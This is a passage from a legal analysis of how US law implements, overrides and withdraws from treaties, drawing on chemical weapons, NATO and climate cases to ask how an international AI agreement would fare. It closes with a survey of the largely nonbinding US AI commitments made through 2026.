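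Once officials have consent or a warrant, anyone who willfully obstructs the inspection breaks the law. But inspectors normally may not see research data, prices or personnel files unless the treaty requires it. The U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation* chapter also bars the government from making a company give up constitutional rights in return for a federal contract. It lets an owner seek compensation from the United States if an international inspector's actions amount to a taking of property.

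An AI statute could borrow much of this. The exclusion of research data would be harder to copy, because experiment records may be the main evidence of a prohibited training run.

### The President's refusal and the ban on exporting samples

Arms control specialists have criticized two provisions most. One lets the President refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The other bars any sample that inspectors collect in the United States from leaving the country for analysis.

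The treaty gives governments no general right to refuse a challenge inspection. The accused government may cover equipment, log off computers and negotiate over which rooms the inspectors enter. The organization's executive council can also stop a frivolous request by a three-quarters vote. If a President used the statute to turn inspectors away altogether, the refusal would be lawful in the United States but very probably a breach of the treaty.

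The objection to the ban on exporting samples is that other governments may doubt test results if the samples must stay in the United States. The treaty provides for outside laboratories approved by the organization, so that a disputed result does not depend on the accused country. Other governments may also pass similar laws, which would make it harder for the United States to prove that another country was cheating.

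Supporters answered that a sample can reveal a company's secret formula or something about unrelated military work, and that a foreign laboratory might leak this information. Inspectors can do much of their analysis on site, and the United States has its own approved laboratories. The rule on samples also had a political defense, because the senators had made it a condition of their consent and a treaty without such protections might have failed.

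Keeping samples in the United States is fairly easy to defend, because it limits who can test them but still allows testing. The President's power to refuse an inspection is harder to defend. The treaty already lets a government protect secrets during an inspection, and a right to keep inspectors out entirely is most useful to a government with something to hide. The power has done little harm so far, because no country requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first quarter century, but that doesn't show what would happen if one asked to inspect an American military site.

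The same argument would arise over AI. A company would have good reason to keep inspectors from taking copies of model weights out of the country, and inspectors could test the model at the data center instead. But if a President could exempt any data center on national security grounds, other countries would expect the most dangerous work to move to exempt data centers.

### How far an implementing statute may reach

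Congress can pass only laws within its constitutional powers, and states sometimes argue that a treaty cannot enlarge those powers. Missouri made that argument against the law protecting migratory birds and lost in *Missouri v. Holland*. Justice Holmes thought the state was relying only on "some invisible radiation" from the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states.

Holmes also stressed the importance of protecting the birds, which no state could do alone because they crossed borders. One version of Senator Bricker's amendment would have reversed the decision by allowing a treaty to take domestic effect only through legislation that Congress could have passed without the treaty. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Missouri v. Holland* (2006) notes that later courts read Congress's power over commerce so broadly that for decades it hardly mattered whether a treaty could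 expand Congress's power.

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her close friend Myrlinda Haynes. Bond took an arsenic compound from the chemical company where she worked, bought another toxic chemical online, and spread them on Haynes's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least two dozen times. Haynes usually noticed the chemicals and suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers the use of almost any toxic chemical to harm someone. She pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

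In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices ruled for Bond. Roberts, writing for six, held that the chemical weapons statute did not cover her crime, and declined to decide whether Congress could punish such a crime under a treaty. States normally prosecute local assaults, and he would not assume that Congress meant to make them federal chemical weapons cases unless it clearly said so. Fox and colleagues describe this as a way to sidestep the constitutional challenge.

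Justice Antonin Scalia thought the statute plainly covered what Bond had done. He argued, and Justice Clarence Thomas agreed, that the Court should have struck down that application of the statute and abandoned Holmes's reasoning. Scalia had the better reading of the text, since Bond had used a toxic chemical to hurt someone. But the majority was more cautious and left *Missouri v. Holland* in place.

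A statute on large AI developers would rarely need to rely on Holmes's opinion in *Missouri v. Holland*. These companies buy chips and sell services across the country and abroad, so Congress can probably regulate them under its commerce power alone. *Bond* would matter more if an agreement also restricted what a hobbyist could do on a home computer. In that case, Congress would be wise to state explicitly that the statute covers such conduct.

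### What repeal would do

If Congress repealed the chemical weapons statute but the United States stayed in the treaty, its federal offenses for making or using chemical weapons would no longer cover future conduct. Prosecutors could generally still pursue earlier crimes. Companies would no longer have to report under the statute, and judges could no longer use its special warrant procedure. A manager who locked the gate to inspectors would no longer be committing the statute's offense of obstructing an inspection.

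The U.S. Code forbids inspections under the treaty unless an American agency has authorized them under the statute. Repealing the statute would remove that restriction too, but would hardly help inspectors, who would need each owner's permission or some other legal authority to enter.

If Congress repealed the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States would still be bound by the treaty under international law and would immediately be violating it. Article VII requires each party to prohibit its people and companies from doing what the treaty bans, and to enforce that prohibition with criminal law. Other countries could demand that the United States pass a new statute.

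If the United States withdrew from the Chemical Weapons Convention but Congress did not repeal the law implementing it, the US obligation to other countries would end, but the law's criminal penalties would remain. Officials could no longer get warrants for routine inspections, because they could no longer swear that the treaty was in force.

The result would be the same for an AI treaty that relied on a similar statute. If Congress repealed the statute, companies could resume a banned training run without breaking that law, but the United States would still have an obligation to other countries to stop the run.

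### Control through money

Congress can also keep the statute but decline to fund it. Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only through an appropriation made by law, so a treaty cannot provide its own funding. Congress has to keep funding inspectors, laboratories and dues to an international organization year after year. An agency that enforced an AI agreement would have to compete for staff with the companies it inspects, so even a modest cut might leave it unable to do its job.

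A funding restriction helped delay the destruction of America's own chemical weapons. In 1996, months before the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress stopped the Army from spending money to build incinerators at depots in Kentucky and Colorado until it had tested other ways of destroying the weapons there. People living nearby feared toxic smoke. Congress was not trying to defeat the treaty, and it later paid for the alternatives. Changes of plan, Pentagon budget cuts and technical problems caused further delays.

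The treaty required the United States to destroy its whole stockpile by 2007, and the other parties extended the deadline to April 2012. When that date passed, about a tenth of the stockpile remained, all of it at those two depots. Workers in Kentucky destroyed the last weapon in July 2023.

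## Withdrawal by the President, from the Taiwan defence treaty to the UN climate convention

Withdrawal ends the international obligation, which an override leaves in place. Presidents usually withdraw without asking Congress. Koh (2018), in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, quotes three other law professors who found that the United States has terminated dozens of treaties since 1979, almost all by the President's action alone. Congress has tried to end treaties directly by statute only once, in 1798.

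Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, other governments can rely on a withdrawal notice from the President or the Secretary of State without having to ask how the United States reached its decision. Taheran (2023) points out in *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* that members of Congress therefore cannot send the notice themselves, but that American law may still limit when the President can send it.

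Many modern treaties have a clause that lets a party leave after a waiting period, during which the treaty still binds it. Leaving a treaty with no such clause is much harder. Hungary tried to leave a 1977 treaty on damming the Danube because it feared environmental damage, and in 1997 the World Court held that the treaty was still in force.

### The French treaties

In 1778, during the Revolutionary War, the United States allied with France and promised to protect French possessions in the West Indies. By 1798 the two countries were close to war. Congress authorized limited hostilities at sea and declared that the treaties with France were no longer "legally obligatory" on the US government or its citizens.

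President John Adams signed the act and revoked the credentials of the French consuls, but he apparently never notified France that the treaties had ended. French negotiators later argued that the act had not released the United States from them. Several American legal writers agreed that it had changed only domestic law. The US Court of Claims, however, decided in 1887 that the act had ended the treaties altogether.

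Thomas Jefferson cited the act in 1801 to support the view that only the legislature can end a treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), many later commentators consider it an anomaly, because in every other case Congress relied on the President to notify the foreign government. The act was also one of a series of war measures, so it may show only what Congress can do under its power to declare war. It is weak evidence that Congress could end a peacetime treaty by itself.

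### How Presidents came to act alone

For the rest of the nineteenth century, Congress and the President usually shared the decision to withdraw, with Congress either authorizing or instructing the President to give notice or approving notice he had already given. In 1846 Congress passed a joint resolution on ending an agreement with Britain over the Oregon Territory. Secretary of State James Buchanan told the American minister in London that "Congress have spoken their will upon the subject", and that the President had a duty to conform.

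In 1899 President McKinley ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland without going to Congress. The government's lawyers were not yet sure that a President could do this alone, and a 1909 memorandum called joint action the more "effective and unquestionable" method. Presidents still acted alone more and more often, especially from the 1930s, and Congress seldom objected.

The law professor Curtis Bradley says in a conversation with Jack Goldsmith, *Can Trump Pull Out of NATO?*, that in some early cases Presidents withdrew from trade treaties that Congress had started to override, so that the United States would not remain in breach. An override may therefore lead to a withdrawal, though it is not itself a withdrawal.

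### The Taiwan treaty

On 15 December 1978 President Carter announced that the United States would recognize the People's Republic of China and end its 1954 defense treaty with Taiwan. He gave notice that the treaty would end on 1 January 1980. Congress had recently stated in a law that the President should consult it before any policy change affecting the treaty, but the provision was only a nonbinding opinion.

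Senator Barry Goldwater, six other senators and eight members of the House sued. In October 1979 a trial judge ruled that Carter needed the approval of two thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses to end the treaty. The D.C. Circuit heard the appeal on 13 November and ruled for Carter on 30 November. On 13 December the Supreme Court, in *Goldwater v. Carter*, ordered the case dismissed without hearing argument and without a majority opinion.

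Four justices, in an opinion by William Rehnquist, thought the case raised a political question, one that judges must leave to Congress and the President. They reasoned that the Constitution does not mention ending treaties and that different treaties might call for different procedures. Lewis Powell thought the Court could decide such a case, but that this one had come too early because Congress had taken no formal action against Carter. If Congress had acted, Powell wrote, the Court would have had a duty to settle the dispute. Thurgood Marshall voted for dismissal without giving a reason. Harry Blackmun and Byron White wanted a full hearing.

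Only Justice William Brennan would have upheld Carter's termination of the Taiwan defence treaty. His reason was particular to Taiwan, since the President has the power to decide which foreign governments to recognize, and ending the treaty was part of recognizing Beijing. Koh rightly complains that government lawyers have overread Goldwater v. Carter ever since, because the Court let one withdrawal stand without deciding who has the power to withdraw.

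### Missile defense

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defenses against long-range missiles. The idea was that each side would be less tempted to strike first if it could not block the other's retaliation. In July 1999 President Clinton signed a statute that made it national policy to deploy, as soon as the technology allowed, a system to defend American territory against a limited missile attack.

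The treaty forbade such a system, but the statute set no date for deployment and did not mention the treaty. In 2000 Clinton postponed the decision to build. Adopting the policy did not itself breach the treaty, but deploying the system while the treaty was in force would have, whatever Congress had declared.

President George W. Bush ended the conflict by withdrawing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002. Representative Dennis Kucinich and 31 other House members sued, but a federal judge dismissed the case, *Kucinich v. Bush*, in 2002. He ruled partly on the ground that the members had not suffered the personal injury needed to sue, and partly on the ground that he considered treaty termination a political question.

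In this case, Congress and the President wanted much the same thing. Congress had adopted a policy that would eventually conflict with the treaty, and the President ended the treaty before that happened.

### Open Skies and the claim of exclusive power

The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. President George H. W. Bush signed it in 1992, and by 2020 it had 34 parties, including Russia. A party may leave after six months' notice.

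In December 2019, while President Trump was considering withdrawal, Congress required the Secretaries of State and Defense to notify four of its committees at least 120 days before the United States gave notice to the other parties. The secretaries also had to state that withdrawal was in the interests of national security and that they had consulted the other parties. Trump signed the law but said he would follow this part only as far as it was consistent with his constitutional powers.

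On 22 May 2020 the secretaries told Congress that the United States would give notice at once. They said Russia had been violating the treaty for years, for example by restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. They made the two statements the law required but did not wait the 120 days.

The timing mattered because of the November election. The 120-day wait would have ended on 19 September, and the treaty's six-month notice period would then have run until March 2021. Lawfare had already noted that compliance would push the exit past the inauguration, when a new President could have taken back the notice. Instead, the United States left on 22 November 2020.

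The Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) gives the Justice Department's reasons for disregarding the law. The office advises the executive branch, which by tradition treats its opinions as binding, though courts and Congress need not. Its argument runs as follows:

1. The Constitution gives the President the executive power and makes the President the only person who speaks for the United States to other governments.
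2. A country leaves a treaty by sending a diplomatic notice. Withdrawal is therefore both an act of diplomacy and a way of carrying out the treaty, since the treaty itself grants the right to leave.
3. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) the Supreme Court held that only the President may recognize foreign governments. It struck down a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace, against the State Department's policy of taking no side on who owned the city.
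4. The country must speak with one voice about leaving treaties too, so Congress may neither forbid a withdrawal nor delay it.

The opinion fully accepts the last-in-time rule. The lawyers wrote that Congress may change a treaty's effect in domestic law, but that the waiting period was instead an attempt to control what the President told foreign governments.

They also relied on history. They had found no case in which Congress kept a treaty in force against a President's wishes. But they had also found no earlier law that tried to prohibit or delay a withdrawal, so the history shows only that the two branches had not yet fought over whether Congress could do this.

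Bradley, in his conversation with Goldsmith, raises the more awkward objection that in 2018 the same office had concluded that Trump could leave the North American Free Trade Agreement, in large part because Congress had not restricted him. If Congress has no power to restrict withdrawals, its silence should not have mattered. The department's lawyers had claimed exclusive power for the President in internal memoranda in 1979 and 1988, about proposals that Congress did not adopt, but the Congressional Research Service thinks the 2020 opinion was the first public claim of this kind.

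### Does leaving require the same votes as joining?

Most scholars accept that a President may leave a treaty when the treaty allows it and Congress has not objected. Section 313 of the *Restatement (Fourth)* takes this position, based on "established practice". According to Taheran, a note to the section adds that if the power to withdraw is shared, the Senate could limit that power when consenting to a treaty, and Congress could possibly limit it by statute.

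Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, rejects the prevailing view, although he served as an adviser on the *Restatement*. Under his "mirror principle" (also called the mirror image rule), leaving an agreement normally requires as much participation by Congress as joining it did. A President could end a true sole executive agreement alone, but would need the approval of Congress or two thirds of the Senate to leave a treaty.

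| Position | May the President withdraw alone if Congress is silent? | May Congress forbid withdrawal by statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department (2020) | Yes | No |
| *Restatement (Fourth)* § 313 (2018) | Yes, if the treaty or international law allows it | Possibly |
| Koh's mirror principle (2018) | Generally not, if Congress or the Senate had a part in joining | Yes, and its approval is normally necessary anyway |

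Koh's rule fits nineteenth-century practice. It is also appealing because the Supremacy Clause lists treaties beside statutes, and a President cannot repeal a statute alone. However, the Constitution does not always require the same votes to undo something as to do it. The Senate must approve senior officials, for example, but the President can dismiss many of them without its consent. More than a century of practice also contradicts Koh's rule, and no court has adopted it.

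The Justice Department's position is harder to defend, since it implies that a power that grew because Congress seldom objected continues even after Congress has passed a law against its use.

### Youngstown's three categories

If a court did decide a withdrawal case, it would probably start from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Justice Robert Jackson wrote a separate opinion, which judges now use for most disputes of this kind. A President's power, he argued, depends on what Congress has done about the subject:

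1. If Congress has authorized the action, the President's power is at its greatest, and courts will strongly presume that the action is lawful. The 1846 notice to Britain about Oregon belongs here.
2. If Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it, the President acts in a "zone of twilight", where both branches may have some authority. The outcome then depends more on events than on legal theory. Carter's exit from the Taiwan treaty and Bush's exit from the missile treaty are examples.
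3. If Congress has forbidden it, the President's power is at its "lowest ebb". The President can win only by showing that the Constitution puts the matter beyond the reach of Congress. The decision not to wait 120 days before leaving the Open Skies Treaty belongs here.

The Jerusalem case, in 2015, seems to be the first in which the Supreme Court upheld a President who defied a statute in this way. Bradley thinks treaties are different. Presidents have always recognized foreign governments on their own and have long insisted that nobody else may. But they need the Senate's consent to join a treaty, and for a century they generally worked with Congress to leave one.

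This seems right, but a President would not necessarily lose. Goldsmith points out that in the Jerusalem case and in *Trump v. United States* (2024), on presidential immunity, the Court did not appear to make the President carry the heavy burden that Jackson had described. It asked only whether the power was exclusive.

### The law against leaving NATO

Congress answered the Justice Department in December 2023 with section 1250A of the defense act for 2024. Under that section, the President may not suspend, denounce or leave the North Atlantic Treaty unless two thirds of the senators present consent or Congress passes an act allowing it. The section also bars spending on an unapproved withdrawal and requires the President to notify Congress at least 180 days before withdrawing. In 2019 Congress had already restricted spending on leaving NATO, but section 1250A appears to be the first statute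 to forbid a President from withdrawing from a treaty.

Senators Tim Kaine and Marco Rubio sponsored it. As Secretary of State, Rubio would now normally handle a withdrawal. A country leaves the treaty by giving one year's notice to the US government, so the United States would have to notify itself.

Under *Youngstown*, the power of a President who ignored section 1250A would be at its "lowest ebb". But somebody would first have to get the dispute into court, and there are two obstacles to that.

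One obstacle to a lawsuit is standing. A person who sues must have suffered a concrete injury of their own, which the defendant caused and a court can put right. A general wish that the government obey the law is not enough. Members of Congress who say that a President bypassed their vote usually fail this test, because the injury is to the whole institution. They would have a better chance if the House or Senate formally authorized the suit. An early Senate version of section 1250A set out a way to do this, but the final version left it out.

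Private plaintiffs look more promising. Bradley suggests American companies with long-term NATO contracts, or Americans who work for the alliance and would lose their jobs. They could argue that the President was costing them money by breaking the law.

The political question doctrine is the other obstacle, but it has weakened since 1979. In the first round of the Jerusalem case, *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), the Supreme Court held that courts can decide whether a President must obey a statute, even on a sensitive foreign policy matter. Section 1250A also supplies the formal opposition from Congress that Powell found lacking in *Goldwater*. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, still find it hard to imagine courts ruling on a law that blocked a withdrawal. They rely on *Goldwater* and *Kucinich*, but no statute forbade the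 withdrawal in either case.

A lawsuit would have to move quickly. Other governments would presume the President's notice to be valid, even if it violated American law. A country can take back a notice before it takes effect, so a ruling within the year could still keep the United States in the alliance, but a later ruling might not. A similar statute protecting an AI treaty would face the same problem, and courts would have less time if the treaty had a shorter notice period.

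Nobody has yet tested the law. In April 2026 Trump said he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO because the allies had not helped reopen the Strait of Hormuz. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026) notes that many people expected him to announce a withdrawal in a speech that night, but he did not.

On 24 September two House members, the Democrat Jimmy Panetta and the Republican Joe Wilson, introduced the NATO Shield Act. The bill would end any step toward withdrawal from NATO after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and would speed up court review. Senior officials told Raufoglu that the administration had "no plans" to leave (*As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*, 2026).

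### The withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum directing the United States to leave 66 international organizations and treaties, according to the World Resources Institute's *STATEMENT* (2026). The memorandum followed a review he had ordered eleven months earlier. The most important treaty on the list was the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate had approved unanimously in 1992 and which almost every country has joined.

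Withdrawal from the convention takes effect one year after written notice, so the memorandum did not itself take the United States out. The United Nations' notification *United States of America* (2026) records that the notice arrived on 27 February 2026, so the United States remains a party until 27 February 2027. Until then it still has obligations under the convention, and the President could cancel the withdrawal.

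Congress has not passed a law like section 1250A for the climate convention. It has paid for some of the convention's work, and opponents of the exit could argue that this funding and the Senate's 1992 vote show that Congress wants to stay. Nevitt and Patel doubt that a court would agree, since paying for a program does not forbid leaving it. They put the exit in Jackson's zone of twilight and expect it to stand. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, calls the exit lawless.

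The Paris Agreement, a 2015 climate accord made under the convention, shows how quickly a US commitment can change when Presidents can join and withdraw on their own. President Obama brought the United States in without a Senate vote. Trump took it out on 4 November 2020, and President Biden brought it back three and a half months later, on 19 February 2021, as 21st Century Chronicle recounts. Trump gave notice again on 27 January 2025, a week after returning to office, and the second withdrawal took effect a year later.

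Nevitt and Patel class the Paris Agreement as a sole executive agreement, which a President can leave at will. Koh disagrees. He argues that Congress has power over commerce and that its long support for work on climate change implicitly authorized Presidents to make climate agreements but not to end them. Neither Congress nor a court stopped either withdrawal.

### Getting back in

A President may want to rejoin a treaty that a predecessor left, and the other parties may not make this difficult. A country joins the climate convention 90 days after it submits the formal document, and the Paris Agreement 30 days after. Nevitt and Patel estimate that a President who took office in January 2029 could return the United States to both within 120 days.

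The harder question is whether American law requires another Senate vote to rejoin. The 1992 vote was unanimous, but getting two thirds of senators to support a climate treaty today would be nearly impossible. Nevitt and Patel describe three routes identified by the law professor Jean Galbraith. The President could ask the Senate to consent again, rejoin by executive agreement, or rely on the Senate's 1992 consent.

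Nevitt and Patel prefer to rely on the Senate's 1992 consent. That resolution has no expiry date and does not limit the United States to one uninterrupted period of membership. They argue that if a President can leave without the Senate, a later President should be able to rejoin using the consent already given. Any conditions in the resolution would apply again.

Their argument is reasonable but not certain to succeed. An opponent could answer that the Senate consented to a single ratification, and that the first President Bush used up that consent when he ratified the convention in 1992. The Senate's resolution does not mention rejoining, but this helps neither side much, because the senators probably never thought about it. No court has decided the question, and the obstacles that keep judges from ruling on withdrawals would probably keep them from ruling on a return as well.

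The Senate's earlier consent is also of little use if the treaty has changed or the President no longer wants to rejoin. In November 2020 the European Leadership Network's *Open Skies* (2020) warned that rejoining the Open Skies Treaty could be "complex and time-consuming", and suggested that the new Congress might declare that the United States was still a member. Congress did not do so, Biden chose not to rejoin, and Russia left in December 2021.

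Congress could stop a President from rejoining by passing a statute that canceled the Senate's old resolution of consent. Nevitt and Patel think the last-in-time rule would then bind the President. The rule fits loosely, since a resolution of consent is neither a law nor a treaty, but *Youngstown* leads to the same result. A President who rejoined against such a statute would be acting with power at its lowest ebb, and could hardly claim an exclusive right to join treaties when the Constitution requires the Senate's consent.

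A President who wanted to rejoin would presumably veto the statute, and Congress would need two thirds of both houses to override the veto. But if Congress passed it under the President who had withdrawn, it would need only ordinary majorities and that President's signature. To rejoin, the next President would have to persuade Congress to repeal the statute or two thirds of the Senate to give new consent.

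## The AI commitments the United States has made so far, and their legal form

As of December 2026, the United States has signed one treaty devoted to AI, a Council of Europe convention, but has not ratified it. Its other international promises about AI are political commitments, which are not legally binding. Congress therefore has almost nothing to override, and a President can abandon most of these promises without giving notice.

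| Commitment | What the United States promised | Legal form | What Congress would have to do to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI (September 2024) | To keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, if it ratifies | Treaty, signed but not ratified | Nothing, because the terms do not yet bind the United States |
| AI dialogue and incident channel with China (September 2026) | To discuss risks and benefits, and to set up a line for incidents | Political commitment | Repeal nothing; it could refuse to pay for them |
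| Shenzhen understanding with China (November 2026) | To keep humans involved in military decisions | Political commitment, apparently oral | Repeal nothing; any contrary statute would prevail |
| G20 Carolina principles (September 2026) | To support research and adoption, and to regulate sparingly | Political commitment | Repeal nothing; it could regulate as it liked |
| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | To protect AI supply chains together with nine other governments | Political commitment | Repeal nothing; it could legislate differently or refuse money |

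The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is a pledge by those companies and not an international agreement. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for all AI.)

### The convention that never reached the Senate

The United States signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 countries, separate from the European Union, that opens some of its treaties to non-members.

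Parties to the convention promise that public authorities, and companies acting for them, will use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For other companies, each country can apply the convention's rules or deal with the risks in its own way. Parties need not apply the convention to national security work, and it mostly excludes research on systems not yet in use. Unlike a draft agreement to halt superintelligence, it does not limit how capable AI systems may become.

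President Biden left office four months later without sending the convention to the Senate, and President Trump does not appear to have sent it either. The signature creates only the interim duty not to defeat the convention's object and purpose. That duty is slight because the convention leaves so much up to each country.

A President can also end the duty with a letter. In May 2002, George W. Bush's administration wrote to the United Nations that the United States did not intend to join the treaty creating the International Criminal Court and that President Clinton's signature no longer carried any legal obligation.

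Ratifying the AI convention might not change much in American courts. Parties must "adopt or maintain" measures to give effect to it, which resembles the promise of future action that John Marshall found in *Foster v. Neilson*, so a court would probably not apply the convention directly. If existing law fell short of the convention, Congress could leave the promise unkept by not passing legislation, as it did after the *Avena* judgment.

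Some binding trade commitments also affect AI, though they mostly protect software from governments. Under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, a country may not demand a foreign company's source code as a condition of letting it sell software there, although regulators can still require the code for a specific investigation. The act that approved the agreement gives federal law priority over it, whichever came first, so Congress does not need the last-in-time rule to override this commitment.

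### Why there is nothing to repeal

Any statute, earlier or later, prevails over a political commitment. Courts presume that Congress doesn't intend to breach international obligations, but that presumption doesn't protect a political commitment, because a statute that contradicts one breaches no such obligation. If the agreement protecting the UN headquarters had been only a joint statement, Judge Palmieri would have had little reason to let the PLO's mission in New York stay open.

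Whether a text is binding depends on what the governments intended, which lawyers judge mainly from the wording. Binding agreements tend to use "shall" and specify when they enter into force. Governments that want to avoid a legal obligation write that they "intend" or "affirm" something. The title is a poor guide, since a "memorandum" or a "declaration" can be binding or non-binding.

The United States now makes many of its international promises through nonbinding agreements. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, argue that the Senate treaty process has been "dying a slow death" for decades. Executive agreements took its place, and nonbinding agreements increasingly overshadow both. They built two databases of more than 3,000 US nonbinding agreements, concentrating on joint statements, communiqués, and formal agreements that departments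 and agencies make.

Most of the AI commitments of 2026 are joint statements or something looser. In April 2024, the American and British technology departments signed an agency-level memorandum on testing advanced models.

Before December 2022, no law required the executive branch to collect nonbinding agreements or report them systematically to Congress. A law passed that month requires reports on those likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy, but Bradley and colleagues think substantial gaps remain. The law exempts instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. It also covers only instruments, so it probably doesn't apply to purely oral understandings. Members of Congress may therefore have trouble finding out what the President has promised, let alone opposing it.

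### The incident channel with China

When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House fact sheet on their Washington summit that September, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and an agreement to set up a communication channel for incidents.

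China published its own list of results in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Its item on AI differs only slightly from the American version. The White House reported that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", whereas the Chinese list calls it AI. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and China "in November 2026". These differences are trivial, but two separately drafted press documents are weak evidence that either government meant to bind itself.

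It is also unclear what would count as breaking the promise. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. That hotline rested on a memorandum both governments signed in 1963, with an annex setting out the cable route and the equipment each would supply.

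Congress could refuse to pay for the channel and the dialogue, but it might not be able to forbid American officials to talk to China. In 2011 it barred the White House science office from spending money on dealings with China unless a law specifically authorized them. The office met Chinese officials anyway. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that Congress could not use the ban to stop the office from conducting diplomacy for the President, but Congress's auditors concluded that the office had broken the law by spending money on the meetings. The same disagreement could arise over the AI channel, and it would be much like the one over the Open Skies Treaty.

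### Human control of military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. China's account of the meeting was more general and called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to a December 2026 article by Catherine Thorbecke.

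Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did release a written declaration in Shenzhen that day. It covers UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons, but its full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI. The paragraph on reducing nuclear risks would have been an obvious place for a promise about human control. Biden and Xi made a narrower promise of that kind in Lima in November 2024, when both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included it in its written account of the meeting.

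An oral promise can bind a country under international law. In 1933 the World Court's predecessor held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat. But the minister was answering a specific request, and he had made a note of what he said. The public evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is mainly an interview with Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in two ways, first speaking of "any military decisions" and later of "no major military operation". Under the second version, either country could let AI carry out a small strike by itself.

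*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. If Congress ordered the Pentagon to buy weapons that attack without human approval, the understanding would be no defense in an American court. China could accuse the United States of bad faith, but its legal claim would be very weak.

### The Carolina principles

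The G20 adopted its Carolina principles on emerging technology at a ministers' meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in early September 2026. The principles call on governments to fund basic research, help turn discoveries into products and encourage people to adopt new technology. They also call on governments to use existing rules for each sector where they can and add regulations only for new issues, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the principles could apply to any new technology and in any legal system.

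This is a political commitment about innovation policy and has little to do with preventing dangerous AI. Congress could pass a strict licensing law for AI developers without violating any international obligation. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, notes that the G20 cannot compel its members, but argues that governments still cite its language when they act at home. Courts would not enforce the principles, but opponents of an AI bill could quote them in a debate.

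### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an initiative the State Department started in December 2025 to make its partners less dependent on concentrated, easily disrupted supplies of minerals and chips.

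The declaration gives the ten governments shared definitions of the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure that need protection. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), sensitive technologies include software, materials and know-how that could give a hostile country a military or economic advantage, and critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems. The declaration also proposes five working groups and calls for stronger enforcement of each country's own protective policies.

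Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the agreement as political cooperation, without the legal obligations of a treaty. The wording supports this, since the governments only "affirm" that protecting the technology is a shared endeavor. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica* likewise calls the wider initiative a declaration of intent. The promises cover keeping technology secure and available, and don't require anyone to make AI systems safer.

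Congress's most practical influence here is over money. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund and said it would work with Congress on the allocation. In August it invited bids for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million available for a single award. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. If Congress refused the money, the declaration would stand, but some of the projects behind it might not happen.

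### The case for informal promises

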